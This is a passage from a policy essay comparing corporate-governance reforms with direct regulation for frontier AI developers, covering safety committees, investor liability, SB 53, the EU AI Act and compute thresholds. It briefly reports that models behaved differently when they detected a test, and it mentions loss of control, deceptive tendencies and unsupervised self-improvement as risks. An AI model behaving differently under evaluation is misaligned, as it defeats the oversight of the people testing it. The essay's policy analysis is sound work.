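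The technical board's effectiveness depends heavily on who elects it. In German companies, shareholders elect the supervisory board, though employees choose up to half of its members in large companies. If investors chose the technical board of an AI developer, they could fill it with people who would open every gate. A part-time board also depends on management for information, which is a common criticism of German supervisory boards.

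### A required safety committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a smaller change. They would amend state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, rather than invent more structures. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that unusual structures had not solved the safety problem. Their main evidence is the departure of OpenAI's safety researchers, including both leaders of its Superalignment team, in the months after the 2023 boardroom crisis.

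The safety committee would be modeled on the audit committee that listed American companies already have. It would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. It would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a system to hold management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could keep a list of willing candidates. They concede that the rule would cost startups money they need to build models, but think the danger justifies the cost.

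Fan and Nguyen's rule would have changed xAI the most, because Elon Musk was its only director when they wrote. It would change OpenAI much less, since OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, while the one they propose would mostly make recommendations. They also present their committee as serving the shareholders, so its members would apparently owe the same duties as any other Delaware director. A rule for startups would also not cover Google, Microsoft or Meta.

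Finding three such people for every developer might be hard. Most experts in AI safety have worked for a developer, own stock in one or hope to be hired by one. Paul Christiano has already served on Anthropic's Trust and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which suggests that the pool is small. Strine thinks American governance rules already favor independence too much over knowledge of the industry. On 65% of the boards of the largest listed American companies, the chief executive is the only director who isn't independent, and the average independent director is 63 years old. Strine would accept some directors who work in the industry, and wants boards to evaluate themselves honestly enough that members who cannot keep up with the technology leave.

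### Getting bad news to the board

A committee or second board cannot act on a danger it has not heard about. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this weakness at OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on dangerous capabilities and decided what to report to management and the board. The chief executive appointed its members, they rotated every year, and the company's published framework gave them no protection against dismissal. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive controlled to tell it about dangers that might require overruling the chief executive.

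Caputo models his remedy on agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, can lose their jobs only for cause and don't depend on Congress for their budget. He would have the board ratify appointments to the safety teams, protect their members from dismissal, and pay them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. A head of safety could then deliver an unwelcome report without risking their income.

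He proposed this as a voluntary measure for developers, but a special company law could require it. He admits that protected officials would cause friction and take resources from useful products. He also notes that American courts have been turning against independent agencies, although their main objection, that Congress may not take executive power away from the president, does not apply to a private company. In practice, managers might stop inviting protected officials to the meetings where they make the real decisions, so the law would also need to guarantee access to people, test results and the models themselves.

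Gadinis also thinks Anthropic is most vulnerable on monitoring. He credits the company with writing good rules and explaining its major decisions. But in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis wants companies to track how they apply their own rules and report their failures, and he sees the outside evaluator Anthropic is developing as a step towards that.

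*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. No standards for the work existed yet. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees also has a reason to go easy on that developer. A company law could remove this dependence by funding evaluations through a levy on every developer and letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

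Employees are another source of information, and often the earliest. Strine suggests turning the board's compensation committee into a workforce committee that both sets pay and hears employees' concerns. Outsiders have much less information. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge a company's governance when the company has to publish so little. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds when the company misses a revenue target. Investors would need a record of every delay that safety staff requested, what it would have cost and whether the company agreed to it, but no American company law requires such a record.

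### Federal charters and government shares

Any state that passed a special company law could lose developers to other states. Congress could prevent this by requiring the largest companies to obtain a federal charter. In 2018, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed such a requirement in the Accountable Capitalism Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have applied to companies in all industries with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their directors would have had to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affected, and employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. State attorneys general could have asked a new federal office to revoke the charter of a company guilty of repeated and egregious lawbreaking.

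The charter would solve the problem of competition among American states, but other parts of the bill fit AI less well. OpenAI would have fallen below the bill's $1 billion revenue threshold when it released ChatGPT in 2022, because it earned far less than that. Revoking a charter is so drastic that a company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably expect the government never to do it. Employee directors might not favour caution. In November 2023, according to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman.

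A government could also hold a golden share, which lets its owner veto certain decisions. Fortune (2025) traces the term to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state companies and wanted to keep a say in how their new owners ran them. In 2025 the US government obtained one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of models above some level of danger, a sale of the company or a move abroad.

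The wording of the power would matter a great deal. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant, points out that a board can listen to anyone with a right to be consulted and then release the model anyway, so only a veto would stop the release.

The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* objects that government ownership suppresses the speed, talent and tolerance for risk that frontier AI needs. It cites OECD research on political interference and poor performance in state-owned companies, which is only partly relevant to a share that carries a veto and no claim on profits. Political interference seems the more serious risk, because an official with a veto over a model's release could trade approval for favours or press a developer to move faster in a race with a foreign rival.

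Two recent plans for public ownership would improve safety less than their size suggests. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company and pay the proceeds to Americans. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman has floated a 5% stake for the government. A stake entitles its owner to profits, but control depends on votes, and Anthropic's founders would keep their votes. A large public stake might also make the government less willing to halt a profitable model.

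### Making managers and investors pay

The remaining proposals change who bears the loss. One would make a named manager responsible for each major danger, as Britain has done in banking since 2016. Each senior manager of a British bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An AI developer could have one named officer for biological risks and another for hacking. Executives could then no longer answer for a failure by claiming that everyone shared the decision.

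It would be unfair, though, to punish an officer who asked for more testing and was overruled. The law would need to give each named officer the power to stop a release, or add the chief executive to the list. Good candidates might still refuse a job in which one mistake could end their career.

Strine would extend liability beyond managers. If even the parent company at the top of the chain cannot cover the harm its AI has done, he would make its individual investors pay. He rejects the theory that shareholders get paid only after a company has met all its other obligations. Companies pay out profits for years, and investors keep the money even if the product later turns out to have done enormous damage, as tobacco, asbestos and opioids did.

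Suppose a developer worth $50 billion does $100 billion of damage and has no insurance. Today the shareholders lose their $50 billion and the victims go uncompensated for the other half of the damage. A law could divide the missing $50 billion among shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so a pension fund with 0.1% of the stock would owe $50 million on top of its lost shares. The fund would then have a strong reason to care about the developer's testing.

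Investors would demand a higher return for taking on extra liability, which would raise the cost of capital for careful and careless developers alike. Collecting from millions of small savers and foreign funds would be slow and expensive. Shareholders who saw trouble coming could also sell to people with no assets to collect. Capping each investor's extra liability, or requiring insurance, would reduce these problems but leave some victims unpaid in the worst disasters.

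### What the law would have to contain

A company law able to restrain AI developers would need eight parts. Legislators could take most of them from these proposals and from the terms OpenAI has already accepted.

| Part | Drafting choice | Proposal that fills it | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | A form developers may choose, or one they must adopt | A compulsory federal charter | Congress would take over a field that states have always run |
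| Purpose | A general aim, or a commitment that a court can test | A mission that names the required evaluations | Evaluations go out of date |
| Content of the duty | Balance safety against profit, or put safety first | OpenAI's charter rule on safety issues, made compulsory | Directors can relabel safety issues, and the rule has no stopping point |
| Board composition and expertise | A committee of the board, or a separate board | A technical oversight board with control of the gates | Few experts are independent |
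| Information reaching the board | Reports through management, or directly from safety staff | Protected safety officials and evaluators paid from a levy | Friction, and managers who work around them |
| Who may sue | Shareholders only, or a public official as well | An attorney general, as in charity law | Few staff and political pressure |
| Remedies | Damages after harm, or orders before it | Court orders, named managers and liability for investors | Judges lack technical knowledge, and capital costs more |
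| Sale and merger | The highest bidder wins, or somebody may refuse | Freedom for directors to refuse, with a public-interest test | Managers may protect themselves, and ministers may play favourites |

The most important question is which developers the law covers. If the special company form is optional, it will attract mainly developers that already intend to be careful, and they can abandon it later, as xAI did. If the law is compulsory, it also needs a test for which companies count as advanced AI developers, such as how much they spend on research.

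Variant objects to corporate purposes such as advancing human well-being, because no fact could ever show that the company had failed to fulfil them. It suggests commitments that a court could measure, such as deploying a frontier model only after a named safety evaluation. But if a statute named today's tests, they would soon become useless and the law would still require them. It would be better for the law to require a testable commitment and let the technical board update the tests publicly every year.

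The content of the duty is harder to draft. Wrigley's bill would let directors favour any of the interests it names. OpenAI's charter, at the other extreme, forbids directors to consider stockholders' interests on safety and security issues. Taken literally, that rule would never allow a release, since another month of testing will nearly always remove a little more risk. A workable middle course would be to make directors count harm to outsiders as if the company had to pay for all of it. They could then stop testing when further tests would cost more than the harm they were likely to prevent. Directors would have to record their estimates, and although nobody could check these precisely, leaving out harm to the public would breach the duty.

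Legislators would also have to decide how far the business judgment rule should protect directors. A new duty would change little if the rule still protected them fully, as the PBC statute shows, but removing that protection altogether would leave judges to decide which models were safe. Gadinis's "social business judgment standard" suggests a compromise in which the rule protects directors only if they follow the required process. A board would keep that protection if it approved a release after hearing the safety officials, but not if it skipped a required step. The statute would also have to stop companies from using exculpation clauses to protect directors who skipped one.

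The power to sue should probably belong to a public official rather than to private outsiders. Musk sued OpenAI while running a competitor, and a law that let anybody challenge a release would invite more suits by competitors. An attorney general has fewer private motives but needs technical staff, which the levy on developers could fund.

The rules on sales must cover models as well as shares. A developer's most valuable asset is the file that contains a trained model, and a buyer who obtains a copy has little need to take over the company. The law should therefore treat a licence or transfer of a dangerous model like a merger and provide the same power to refuse it.

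### One release under two laws

Suppose that a listed Delaware developer, again worth $50 billion, has a model ready for release. Its safety team thinks there is a 2% chance that criminals will use the model to do $100 billion of damage to electricity grids, for which the company would be liable. Another four weeks of testing would cut the chance to 1%, but would cost $600 million in profit. (All the figures are invented.)

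The tests are worth doing for the world as a whole, because removing one percentage point of risk saves $1 billion on average. But the shareholders can lose at most the company's $50 billion, so the tests save them only $500 million on average, which is too little to make the tests worthwhile for them. Directors whose sole focus is stockholder wealth therefore have a reason to release the model now.

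The duty to count harm to outsiders would reverse that answer, since the board would have to compare $600 million with the full $1 billion. Making investors pay the shortfall would also reverse it. Shareholders would then stand to lose $100 billion in total, so even a board that cared only about them would do the tests. Because the two reforms work differently, one could still lead the board to test if the other failed.

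The rest of the law determines whether the board may make the comparison and what happens if the board gets it wrong.

| Stage | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Special company law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safety team asks for four weeks | The chief executive can refuse, and can usually dismiss the head of safety | The head of safety reports to the technical board and keeps the job |
| The company decides | Management can release the model unless the board has reserved the decision | Nobody can release it until the technical board opens the gate |
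| An outsider objects before release | A shareholder can sue, with little chance of success | The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the gate |
| A rival offers to buy the company and release the model at once | Once the board decides to sell for cash, it must seek the best price | The board can refuse because of the danger, and so can the government |
| The damage occurs | The company pays until its money runs out, and directors probably owe nothing | Investors cover the shortfall, and anyone who bypassed the gate is personally liable |

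A Delaware developer could voluntarily adopt some of the rules in the right-hand column, as OpenAI has done. The special law would require the developer and its competitors to adopt all of them.

Even then, the result depends on the safety team's estimate. If the technical board decided that the chance of disaster was 0.5% and that testing would halve it, four more weeks of testing would save only $250 million on average, and the board could properly release the model that day. It might be right, but there is little evidence for such figures, and the people who produce them work for the company, however well the law protects their jobs. The law would also set no limit on the danger, so a board that found a 10% chance of disaster could still go ahead if the tests were slow, the profits were large and it had done the calculation correctly.

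## The case for regulating AI developers directly

Supporters of direct regulation think the public should decide how much danger is acceptable, a decision that even a special company law would leave to the board. Few of them think company law is useless, but they object that directors owe their duties to the company and its owners, while the worst harms from AI would fall on everyone else.

### What the owners can lose

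Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion has a model ready for release. If all goes well, the release will earn its owners $100 billion. There is a 1% chance that it will instead do $20 trillion of harm, mostly to strangers. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Everyone together | The owners alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain | 99% of $100 billion = $99 billion | 99% of $100 billion = $99 billion |
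| Expected loss | 1% of $20 trillion = $200 billion | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion |
| Result | A loss of $101 billion | A gain of $89 billion |
| Highest risk at which releasing pays | About 0.5% | About 9% |

As the last row shows, at any risk between 0.5% and 9%, directors who calculate honestly and serve their stockholders faithfully will release a model that the world would be better off without. They will also spend too little on safety, because halving the 1% risk would be worth about $100 billion to everyone together but only $5.5 billion to the stockholders.

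These sums leave out what users gain from the model. If they gained another $150 billion, the release would be worth the risk for everyone, so the calculation doesn't always favour caution. But it shows that the owners' profit is a poor guide to whether a release is a good idea.

The owners' loss in the table already assumes that civil liability works perfectly, with courts tracing all the harm to the model and making the company pay until it has nothing left. Lawsuits are a good remedy for harm that a company can afford to pay for. If the model did $5 billion of damage, this developer could pay for all of it, and the prospect of paying would push it towards the right amount of testing. If the model did $20 trillion of damage, the victims would recover 5% at most, and less if they struggled to prove negligence, and no insurer could cover the other $19 trillion.

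The owners may be less insulated than this suggests, since many are pension and index funds that hold a slice of the whole economy and would lose far more than their shares in the developer if the economy collapsed. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made a similar argument when he sued the company's directors for pursuing Meta's profits at the expense of its investors' other holdings. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2024 because directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of that one company, not as owners of other investments.

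### Tallarita's argument for public government

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who writes on corporate governance, set out the general case in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost the fight over his return. According to Board Agenda, he thinks a company serious about a social purpose must restrain both its executives and its investors. Even that is not enough, because directors independent of both still need a reason to pursue the social goal. He suggests outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives tied to the purpose. He also wants directors with more "cognitive distance" from the people building the technology, meaning that they see its risks differently.

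Tallarita writes that nobody has yet designed a corporate structure that reliably withstands the profit motive, and that the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable. If an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a cautious board to "pull the plug". He therefore concludes that corporate governance can help during a transition but "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

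His pessimism about structures looks somewhat weaker than it did in 2023, since OpenAI's safety committee has formally delayed releases twice without a revolt. But the case for government regulation does not depend on every board failing, because even a perfect board controls only one company, and the public still faces the danger if any other developer releases an equivalent model. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies with the most elaborate internal safeguards, accepts this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk.

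### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

Some laws already regulate advanced AI developers directly, though most of this regulation concerns disclosure. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months later, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI but places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models.

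| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main coverage | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same | All suppliers to the EU market; stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Document models; for systemic risk, also test models, reduce risks and secure them |
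| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
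| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 gives legal force to the safety policies that developers had already adopted voluntarily. A large developer must write a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But the developer decides what to promise in the framework, so it can commit to little. It can also weaken the framework later by publishing the new version with a justification.

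Neither American law lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines.

The EU's powers are much stronger. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also apply the stricter duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if the model's capabilities justify that. The fines are much larger too. For a developer with a hypothetical $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But these powers cover only models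 supplied in the EU, so a developer could keep selling a model in America after withdrawing it in the EU.

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, which is called federal pre-emption. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself override a state statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

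In July, Obernolte introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. Stanton reported on November 30 that AI legislation had largely stalled. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

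Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could strengthen or weaken direct regulation. A national law that required audits would protect Californians more than SB 53 does, but one that cancelled state rules and replaced them with little would leave oversight of developers to their own boards.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Together they go well beyond the existing American laws:

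- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Evaluators from outside would work inside each developer with roughly the access of an employee.
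- A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much stronger new model would have to wait before developers could use it to build its successor.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle matters most for the comparison with company law because it covers decisions that customers never see. A model can do harm while its developer is training it or using it only inside the company, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed, and a rule that applies only from the point of sale comes too late to prevent that harm. Amodei would require a defined administrative process for blocking decisions, to keep officials from making them arbitrarily or in secret.

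Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The difference illustrates his case for legislation, since if only one company waited two months, it would fall behind.

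Other developers made similar requests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees, but here it suggests that a market leader is asking for rules that will hold back its competitors.

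The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a new company can. Amodei also wants tighter export controls against China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and both would protect Anthropic's lead. An earlier draft bill from the company would also have given the government only modest power to block models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, officials could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is close to SB 53's definition of catastrophe. Investors did not seem to think the November plan would hurt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is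 weak evidence.

The charge applies less well to the speed limit. A waiting period most disadvantages the company whose newest model is best at AI research, and in late 2026 that may well have been Anthropic. The power to block training would also threaten whichever company first reached the most dangerous capabilities.

Some critics of Amodei reach a different conclusion from Sacks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf nonetheless agrees that commercial incentives make serious harm more likely and thinks regulation can change them. On that view, the industry's influence is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, not for leaving the matter to company boards, which are closer to the industry than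 any agency is.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most AI laws define which models are dangerous enough to regulate, usually by the number of operations used to train them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is a mistake and that legal duties should instead depend on the company, for instance on how much it spends on AI research.

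Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a number that no research had linked to catastrophic danger. Supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But that autumn's breakthrough, OpenAI's o1, got better results by working through a problem at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold. The danger from such models depends partly on how much computing power they use when running, which a count of training operations leaves out. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had made a similar point in January 2025 about laws that assume bigger training runs are the route to more capable AI.

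Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and a regulator would have to decide whether the computing that produced the text counts. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier point, and a model that kept learning after release would never finish training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could settle each of these questions, but they expect states to settle them differently and developers to design their training to stay just under the threshold.

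An obvious alternative is to regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. One objection is that this would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. If a test for deception could bring a company under costly rules, the company would save money by skipping the test.

Rules about individual models would also miss some of the worst failures, which have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the algorithm behind its next system, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing theft and sabotage. A weak model that can provide information about biological weapons and a strong model that can't might each pose a tolerable risk until someone connected them.

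Regulating uses of AI has different problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Its wording was so broad that a small firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media. The bill would have burdened thousands of ordinary businesses, none of which could have detected a deceptive tendency that a model had acquired in training.

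Their sample rules would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In mid-2025 they counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. Start-ups would be exempt, and a legislator with no technical training could understand the test. The threshold would also need fewer updates, because the list of companies that can spend that much changes much more slowly than their models.

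One argument for regulating AI developers directly is based on a comparison with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a change in the manufacturer's procedures does not make pills that have already left the factory more dangerous. Much of banking law regulates the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. AI systems can also become more dangerous after release, since developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

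Although this approach starts from the company, it is still direct regulation. A company's size would determine whether it must obey a set of public rules, which the state would enforce against the company itself. A developer controlled by a charity would have the same obligations as one controlled by its founder. The approach would not change whom directors serve, who elects them or which shareholders can sue.

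Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those obligations should be. A mild version might require developers to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities, the tests they had run, and any decision likely to produce a big jump in capability. Because disclosure would follow a schedule, nobody would have to argue over whether an updated model counts as "new". The strictest version might have the state license and continuously inspect developers, as it does nuclear power stations.

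Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two ways the scheme might fail. Companies could split their research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and with so few developers at the frontier, the split would be easy to notice. They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities may spread until companies far behind the frontier can build a model that helps with a biological weapon. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, beyond making hospitals, power grids and similar systems harder to attack.

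A spending test could also miss a frontier developer if training becomes cheap enough to reach the frontier for less than $1 billion. So far, leading companies have tended to spend their savings on more research, which keeps them above the threshold, but a government that relied on the test would have to keep checking that this was still true.

### What Anthropic's training figures add

In 2025, critics of compute thresholds had to rely on educated guesses because developers kept their training figures secret. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the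 initial one. A commenter there adds that the largest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan said only "most".

Under SB 53, a developer with enough revenue that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework and follow it. But the duty to publish a report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold, which on these figures would exclude most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

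Ball and Ramakrishnan were right that a fixed training-compute threshold would fit poorly over time, and if anything they understated the problem. They expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025, so the law's lasting flaw would be covering too many models. But better algorithms kept many of Anthropic's leading models below such a threshold. This evidence comes from one company, which thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the same threshold may cover more of their models.

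Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the law's computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects this to burden Anthropic more than most other developers, which counts in the company's favour against the charge of regulatory capture. But if, for illustration, the computing needed for a given capability fell to a fifth of its previous level each year, this tenfold cut would restore the law's coverage for only about 17 months.

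A technical measure of capability might stay useful for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it would probably not reflect the kind of improvement that made o1 a surprise.

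California is considering a mix of the two approaches. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. It would limit the share of computing power they may devote to that research and make them wait before using a new model to automate it. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

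Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry most about its compute test. Both limits exempt models below 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its automated research with smaller models, which may soon be better than the previous generation's large ones. The $1 billion threshold also counts only spending on models above that compute level, so a developer might escape coverage by training smaller ones. The exemption thus brings back the weakness that the spending trigger was supposed to fix. They recommend removing or revising it.

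### Ignorance and delay

Regulators know much less about AI than developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who support regulation, say government is short of technical expertise and capacity. An official who can halt a model but cannot evaluate it may block harmless products and approve dangerous ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers could demand such evidence without the company's permission and keep it confidential, as bank supervisors do. The regulator would still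 have to interpret the evidence, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain about what much of the redacted material meant.

The objection also applies to company law, probably with more force. An agency can at least hire specialists and compare several developers, which no single board can do.

The objection that direct regulation would come too late is harder to answer. SB 27's limits would begin on April 1, 2027, which is very fast for a statute, but one of the analysts supporting it has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Independent checks on what companies report about their computing would not begin until October 2028. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress passed.

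Legislators can reduce the delay by giving an agency standing powers to act without a new statute each time the technology changes. SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services impose other limits on the pace of AI from July 2027. Such powers let the law respond faster, but they also give more discretion to officials whom developers will lobby. Company law is also slow. The oversight suit against Meta's directors reached trial six years after the company agreed to pay its federal penalty.

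### How the two kinds of law compare

| | Company law | Direct regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | The company and its shareholders; a public purpose can add others, who usually cannot sue | The public |
| Who enforces | The board or shareholders; an attorney general if a charity is involved | A public agency or attorney general |
| When it acts | Directors can act at any time; courts usually act after a loss | Before training or release if the statute requires approval; otherwise after a violation or incident |
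| What it can order | Damages paid to the company, a halt to a breach of duty, or new directors | Tests, disclosure and fines; under stronger laws, a halt to training or the withdrawal of a model |
| Whom it binds | One company at a time, according to its charter | Every developer that meets the legal test |

The right-hand column describes what direct regulation can do, but California and New York have so far done only part of it. OpenAI's internal committee has more power to stop a release than either state's AI law provides. A supporter of company law could fairly argue that having a cautious board now is better than waiting for a strong regulator that Congress may never create.

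Direct regulation can be combined with company law, and a public rule can make it easier for a board to be cautious. Suppose that two months of extra testing would cost a developer $3 billion, including $2.5 billion in business lost to rivals that release sooner (invented figures). If a statute required every developer to test for two months, most of the $2.5 billion loss would disappear, and the directors would no longer have to explain the delay to stockholders. Directors who knowingly ignored the statute would also breach their duty of loyalty under company law.

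Statutes can also regulate a company's internal governance. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance that will ensure it carries out its safety procedures. The developer must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must generally share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This reporting requirement addresses the problem Caputo found at OpenAI, where news of a danger reached the board through people the chief executive controlled. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for example to a board committee.

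Ball and Ramakrishnan mention stronger possibilities, such as a compulsory chief risk officer reporting directly to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Such a rule would be direct regulation, because the state would impose it on every large developer and punish those that refused. Whether it worked would depend on details that company lawyers have argued about for decades. If the chief executive could dismiss the risk officer, or if the directors who received the warnings owed their seats to the founder, a developer could comply with the statute and still release a model despite the warnings.

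## Whether a safety mission survives commercial pressure

A public purpose, a controlling charity and a compulsory safety committee all leave dangerous decisions to people inside the company. They work only if those people keep choosing caution after it becomes expensive. If a company's commitment to its mission usually weakens within a few years, careful drafting of the charter makes little difference.

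### Why shareholders with a conscience still sell

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales gave the name "amoral drift" to the tendency of listed companies to give up their social aims. Their argument does not depend on shareholders being greedy.

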